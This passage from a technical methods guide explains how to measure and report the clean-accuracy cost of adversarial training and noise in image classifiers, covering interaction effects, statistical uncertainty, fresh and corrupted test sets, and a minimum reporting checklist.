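| Training-only noise | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Inference noise | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Adversarial, training-only noise | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Adversarial, inference noise | 9.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 |

Adversarial training alone lowers clean accuracy mostly by widening the gap between training and test accuracy. Adding noise at inference lowers clean accuracy by only another 1.5 points, but about two thirds of the total drop then comes from a poorer fit to the training data, so different remedies are worth trying.

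The interaction measures whether the costs of the two treatments add up:

interaction = cost of both − cost of noise alone − cost of adversarial training alone

It is zero if the costs simply add, positive if the combination costs more than the sum, and negative if it costs less. For training-only noise it is 7.7 − 0.4 − 8.0 = −0.7 points, and for inference noise it is 9.5 − 2.5 − 8.0 = −1.0. The same subtraction works on each part of the cost:

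| Noise (invented) | Interaction | From fit | From gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-only | −0.7 | +0.7 | −1.4 |
| Inference | −1.0 | +1.5 | −2.5 |

In both cases, combining the two treatments damages the fit more than their separate effects would suggest, but the noise also narrows the gap more in adversarial training. Training-only noise takes 0.4 points off the standard network's gap of 5 points and 1.8 points off the adversarial network's gap of 11, as expected of a regulariser, because the adversarial network overfits more. The same noise therefore lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 points in ordinary training and raises it by 0.3 points in adversarial training, so generalising from either setting alone would give the wrong sign for the other.

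This calculation is valid only if σ and ε are the same in the separate and combined groups. If each group uses its own best settings, the result mixes the interaction with the effect of changing σ and ε.

Whether the effects interact also depends on the scale. Inference noise raises the standard network's error from 5.0% to 7.5%, which is an increase of 2.5 points or a factor of 1.5. The adversarial network's error is 13.0% without this noise, so its predicted error with the noise is 15.5% if the noise adds 2.5 points and 19.5% if it multiplies error by 1.5. A measured error of 15.5% would mean no interaction in points but a large negative one in ratios. Points are the natural choice here because the split into fit and gap uses them, but experimenters should choose the scale before seeing the results.

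### The closest published grid

The nearest published match to this design is in a study with a different aim. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 pretrained ImageNet networks, including ResNet-50s trained with Gaussian noise alone and ones that combined it with adversarial training. These are their clean accuracies:

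| σ in training | Noise only (%) | Noise and a two-step attack (%) | Noise and one-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.69 | – | – |
| 0.25 | 70.29 | 67.87 | 60.47 |
| 0.5 | 64.24 | 62.19 | 54.66 |
| 1 | 53.12 | 51.87 | 44.28 |

The two empty cells are adversarial training without noise, so the interaction as defined above can't be calculated. But the other cells show that extra noise lowers clean accuracy by about the same amount with and without adversarial training. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowers it by 17.2 points with noise only, 16.0 with the two-step attack and 16.2 with one-step PGD. Over this range the two effects very nearly add, with an interaction of about −1 point. Each cell is a single network, though, and even the weakest noise here lowers clean accuracy by 5.4 points, so milder noise might behave differently.

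At equal robustness, noise also seems to reduce clean accuracy less than adversarial training does, though the attacks used to measure robustness were weak. The σ = 0.25 network has about 64% accuracy under PGD, while a ResNet-50 that another team adversarially trained at ℓ∞ 4/255 has about 60%, and its clean accuracy is 7.9 points lower. The PGD figure averages four attacks, the largest at ℓ∞ 2/255, half the budget used in the adversarial training. The listed attack settings also don't include averaging over noise draws, so the noisy networks' figures would be too high if their noise was on during testing.

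### How uncertain the differences are

A clean accuracy of 95% on 10,000 test images has a sampling error of √(0.95 · 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.22 points. If two networks had been tested on separate sets of images, the difference between their accuracies would have a sampling error of about 0.31 points.

In practice both networks classify the same images, and an image that both get right or both get wrong has no effect on the difference. Suppose the standard network alone is right on 300 images and the noisy network alone is right on 250. The difference and its error are then:

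(300 − 250) / 10,000 = 0.5 points

√(300 + 250) / 10,000 ≈ 0.23 points

The difference is 2.1 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least this large about 3% of the time. If we treat the two accuracies as independent, the difference is 1.6 standard errors, and the probability rises to 11%. Pairing reduces the standard error more when the networks disagree on fewer images. If the same half-point difference came from 75 images that only one network classified correctly and 25 that only the other did, the standard error would be 0.1 points.

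This calculation accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test images. Retraining the same two networks from new random starts or drawing new inference noise could also change the result.

| Source of variation | How to measure it | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | Paired differences, image by image | Use more test images |
| Training runs | Spread of accuracy over random starts | Train more networks |
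| Noise draws | Spread over repeated tests of the same weights | Repeat the test more often |

Noise draws usually matter least. If a stochastic network gets 1,000 of the 10,000 images right on half its passes and is consistent on the rest, its accuracy varies by √(1,000 · 0.25) / 10,000, or about 0.16 points, from one pass through the test set to the next. Averaging the accuracy of ten such tests reduces this to 0.05. (Averaging the network's predictions is something else, because that changes the network being scored.)

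With K training runs per group and R noisy tests per run, the errors combine roughly like this:

total² ≈ images² + (runs_A² + runs_B²) / K + draws² / (K · R)

If the test images contribute an error of 0.20 points, the training runs in each group 0.20 and the noise draws 0.16, the total error is 0.38 points with one run per group and one test. With five runs per group and ten tests of each run, it is 0.24. With 20 runs it is still 0.21, because the test images now account for nearly all of it. Testing one network 50 times with new noise reduces only the error from the noise draws, so it can't replace five training runs.

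Runs can vary much more than this. Wiemann and colleagues report a standard error of 0.3 points for five seeds. If that reflects differences between runs, single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.3 · √5 ≈ 0.7 points. An experiment on such networks would then need about a dozen runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.8 points, the gain they report from Gaussian noise.

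The interaction is less certain than the separate drops in accuracy because it combines four groups. With five runs per group and a standard deviation of 0.20 points between runs, variation between runs alone gives it a standard error of √(4 · 0.20² / 5) ≈ 0.18 points. To estimate the error from the choice of test images, one can calculate the same combination for each image, using the share of runs in each group that classify it correctly, and divide the standard deviation over images by √10,000. If that standard deviation is 0.3, the error is 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points, and the total is about 0.35 points. The interaction of −0.7 in the invented example would then be two standard errors from zero. It would be reasonable to call it suggestive and train more networks.

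Six groups, two checkpoints and three training-set sizes also allow dozens of comparisons. Even if no treatment had any effect, about one in twenty would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Naming the two or three main comparisons in step 2 makes it less likely that these chance results will be mistaken for real effects.

### Whether the cost shrinks with more data

The smaller training sets in step 7 should be subsets of the larger ones, with the classes in equal proportions. Each needs its own standard network as a baseline. The number of weight updates should stay the same at every size, because otherwise a smaller set would also mean shorter training. The sweep over σ has to be repeated at each size because stronger noise tends to work better on smaller sets.

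Croce and colleagues also saw a milder trade-off between clean and robust accuracy among leaderboard networks that used extra data. Those networks differ in many ways besides data, so the matched subsets would be stronger evidence.

Results from three training-set sizes can't be reliably extended to unlimited data. Suppose the drop in clean accuracy is 14.0 points with 12,500 images, 11.5 with 25,000 and 9.8 with 50,000 (again invented). The first doubling reduces the drop by 2.5 points and the second by 1.7, or 68% as much. If every further doubling has 68% of the effect of the one before, the drop levels off at about 6.2 points. But an error of 0.3 points in the middle figure, well within the errors above, would change this estimate considerably. If the figure should be 11.2, the drop levels off at 8.4 points, and if it should be 11.8, the projected drop falls below zero. The three results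 are therefore convincing evidence that the drop shrinks over this range, which supports a shortage of data as part of the cause, but they don't show whether it would ever disappear.

### Fresh test sets

Researchers have used the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for years to choose between methods, so some of the progress could be luck with those images. That luck would affect the measured drop in clean accuracy if one kind of training benefited from it more than another. Standard networks have had the most tuning, so their accuracy could be inflated, which would make the drop look too large.

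*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) introduced a new test set, now known as CIFAR-10.1, to check for this. CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images filed under keywords. Recht's team worked out how often each keyword occurs in CIFAR-10 and drew about 2,000 unused images in the same proportions. One author selected images following the original instructions, a second reviewed them, and the team removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was finished.

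The follow-up by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, added ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 pictures. It separated three possible causes of a drop in accuracy on new images: reuse of the old test set, a difference between the old and new pictures, and sampling error. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.1 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNetV2, far more than sampling error could explain. Reuse is also an unlikely cause. It should have hurt the newest networks most, since they came after the most tuning. Instead, they lost the least accuracy, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. The new pictures are probably just slightly harder. When the team kept only the easiest candidate pictures, ImageNet accuracies returned almost exactly to the original level.

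The size of the drop on ImageNetV2 also depends on how its builders chose the pictures. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) cites a later estimate that correcting statistical biases in that process shrinks the drop to 3.6 points. The drop is therefore a poor measure of how well a network generalises, and it is safer to compare networks on the same new pictures.

Even then, the cost on the new images will differ from the original cost without any reuse. For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues fitted this line, with both accuracies in percent:

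new accuracy = 1.69 · original accuracy − 72.7

The hypothetical standard and adversarial networks, which score 95.0% and 87.0% on CIFAR-10, would be expected to score 87.9% and 74.3% on CIFAR-10.1. The gap grows from 8.0 to 13.5 points only because differences on the old test set are about 1.7 times as large on the new one. A gap clearly below 13.5 points would be a sign of reuse. With 2,000 images, an accuracy of 88% has a sampling error of 0.7 points, so the check works for the large drop in accuracy from adversarial training but not for training-only noise, where the expected difference is about as large as the error.

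The line above comes from networks with 83–98% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so its range excludes adversarially trained networks with less than about 83% clean accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) used CIFAR-10.1 to guard against test-set reuse, and found that two networks trained on deliberately mislabelled adversarial examples reached 44% and 55%, better than a linear fit predicts. Beating the line at such low accuracies means little, because it reaches zero at 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and so can't be right that far down.

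Taori and colleagues dealt with this by fitting the trend on a scale that stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. They call a network's distance above the trend its effective robustness:

effective robustness = new accuracy − new accuracy predicted from the original accuracy

On ImageNetV2, the noise-trained ResNet-50s in the grid are between 0.04 and 0.28 points above the trend, and their counterpart without noise is 0.31 points above it. Those trained with both noise and one-step PGD range from 0.45 points below the trend to 0.20 above, and the ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255 is 0.53 above. Standard ResNet-50s vary about as widely, with one 0.77 points below the trend. The noisy and adversarially trained networks do about as well on new images as their clean accuracy predicts, so reuse of the original test set does not explain their lower scores on it.

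Croce and colleagues found that more robust networks were also more accurate on CIFAR-10.1 and on CINIC-10, which has pictures of the same classes from another source. They point out that such networks often have higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself, which could explain the pattern even if robustness did not contribute.

A network can be above the trend and still be less accurate than the one it replaces, so the results should include both its distance from the trend (its effective robustness) and the plain difference in accuracy. Taori's team tested networks on short stretches of video and counted a network as correct only if it classified every similar neighbouring frame correctly. On one of the two video sets, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points above the trend, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than an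 ordinary ResNet-50.

### Corrupted test sets

CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C contain the original test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, at five strengths each. They measure performance on shifted data, so they can't be used to measure the clean gap, which compares accuracy on training and test images from the same source. Subtracting accuracy on corrupted images from clean training accuracy would mix poor generalisation with sensitivity to the corruption.

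In one matched pair of ResNet-50s from Taori and colleagues, training with Gaussian noise of random strength lowered clean accuracy from 76.14% to 72.97% but raised average accuracy over their 38 kinds of corruption from 42.13% to 45.56%. Constant noise did worse on both measures. The σ = 0.25 network in the grid lost 5.4 points on clean images and 1.1 on corrupted ones.

Whether adversarial training helps or hurts on corrupted images seems to depend on the dataset. On corrupted ImageNet images, the ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 does worse than a standard one, as in the VOneNet study. On CIFAR-10-C, Croce's team found that robust networks, especially those trained with an ℓ2 budget, tend to do much better than standard ones.

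A network trained with noise has an unfair advantage on the noisy part of these sets, so Wiemann and colleagues also give an average without the noise corruptions. By that measure, interleaved Gaussian noise lowered the error on CIFAR-100-C from 47.1% to 43.2%. This drop of 3.9 points compares with 5.1 over all corruptions, so most of the benefit carried over to other kinds of corruption. AugMix without added noise did far better, with an error of 34.6%.

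Their noise also helped a little on ImageNet-R, which shows 200 ImageNet classes in altered forms. The error fell from 63.2% to 61.8% for ResNet-50 with impulse noise and from 55.9% to 53.8% for the transformer with Gaussian noise. But adding Gaussian noise to a ResNet-50 trained with Cutout raised the error by 0.9 points.

### Reading the results and reporting them

| Pattern | Conclusion it supports |
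|---|---|
| Clean training accuracy falls about as much as clean test accuracy | The treatment worsens the fit |
| Clean training accuracy holds while the clean gap grows | The treatment worsens generalisation |
| The gap grows, but the cost shrinks with each larger training set | A shortage of data causes part of the cost |
| Clean accuracy recovers when the noise is switched off at test | Random errors cause the loss, not the changed weights |
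| One method costs less at the same ε but not at equal robust accuracy | Its lower cost came from being less robust |
| The interaction is near zero, with a small error | The costs of noise and adversarial training add |
| The interaction is clearly negative | The combination costs less than the sum, though it may still cost more than either treatment alone |
| The cost differs between the chosen and final checkpoints | Training length is part of the effect |
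| The cost on a fresh test set is clearly below the trend | Tuning on the old test set may have favoured the standard network |
| Accuracy rises only on noisy corruptions | The network has learned to handle that noise, with no sign of wider benefit |
| The difference is smaller than two standard errors | Undecided, which is not the same as no cost |

Bunzel argues that papers on robust networks should always report the difference in clean accuracy from a standard network, because a reader who sees only "84%" can't tell a 2-point sacrifice from a 10-point one. That difference is the first item of a minimum report, but it can't be interpreted without the others:

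- the clean accuracy of a standard network trained with the same recipe, and the resulting cost;
- clean, noisy and attacked accuracy on both training and test data, from the same frozen weights, at the chosen and final checkpoints;
- σ with its units, where the noise enters and when it is on, and ε with its norm;
- the architecture, all training images including generated ones, the augmentation, the number of weight updates and the number of tuning trials for each group;
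- the attack, with its steps, restarts and noise draws, and the number of passes behind each prediction of a stochastic network;
- clean accuracy at a stated robust accuracy, or the whole curve from the sweep;
- the number of training runs and the spread between them, with the paired error over test images and the spread over noise draws given separately;
- results on corrupted pictures with the noise types listed apart from the rest;
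- each network's prediction for every test image, as a file, so that others can calculate paired differences against networks of their own.
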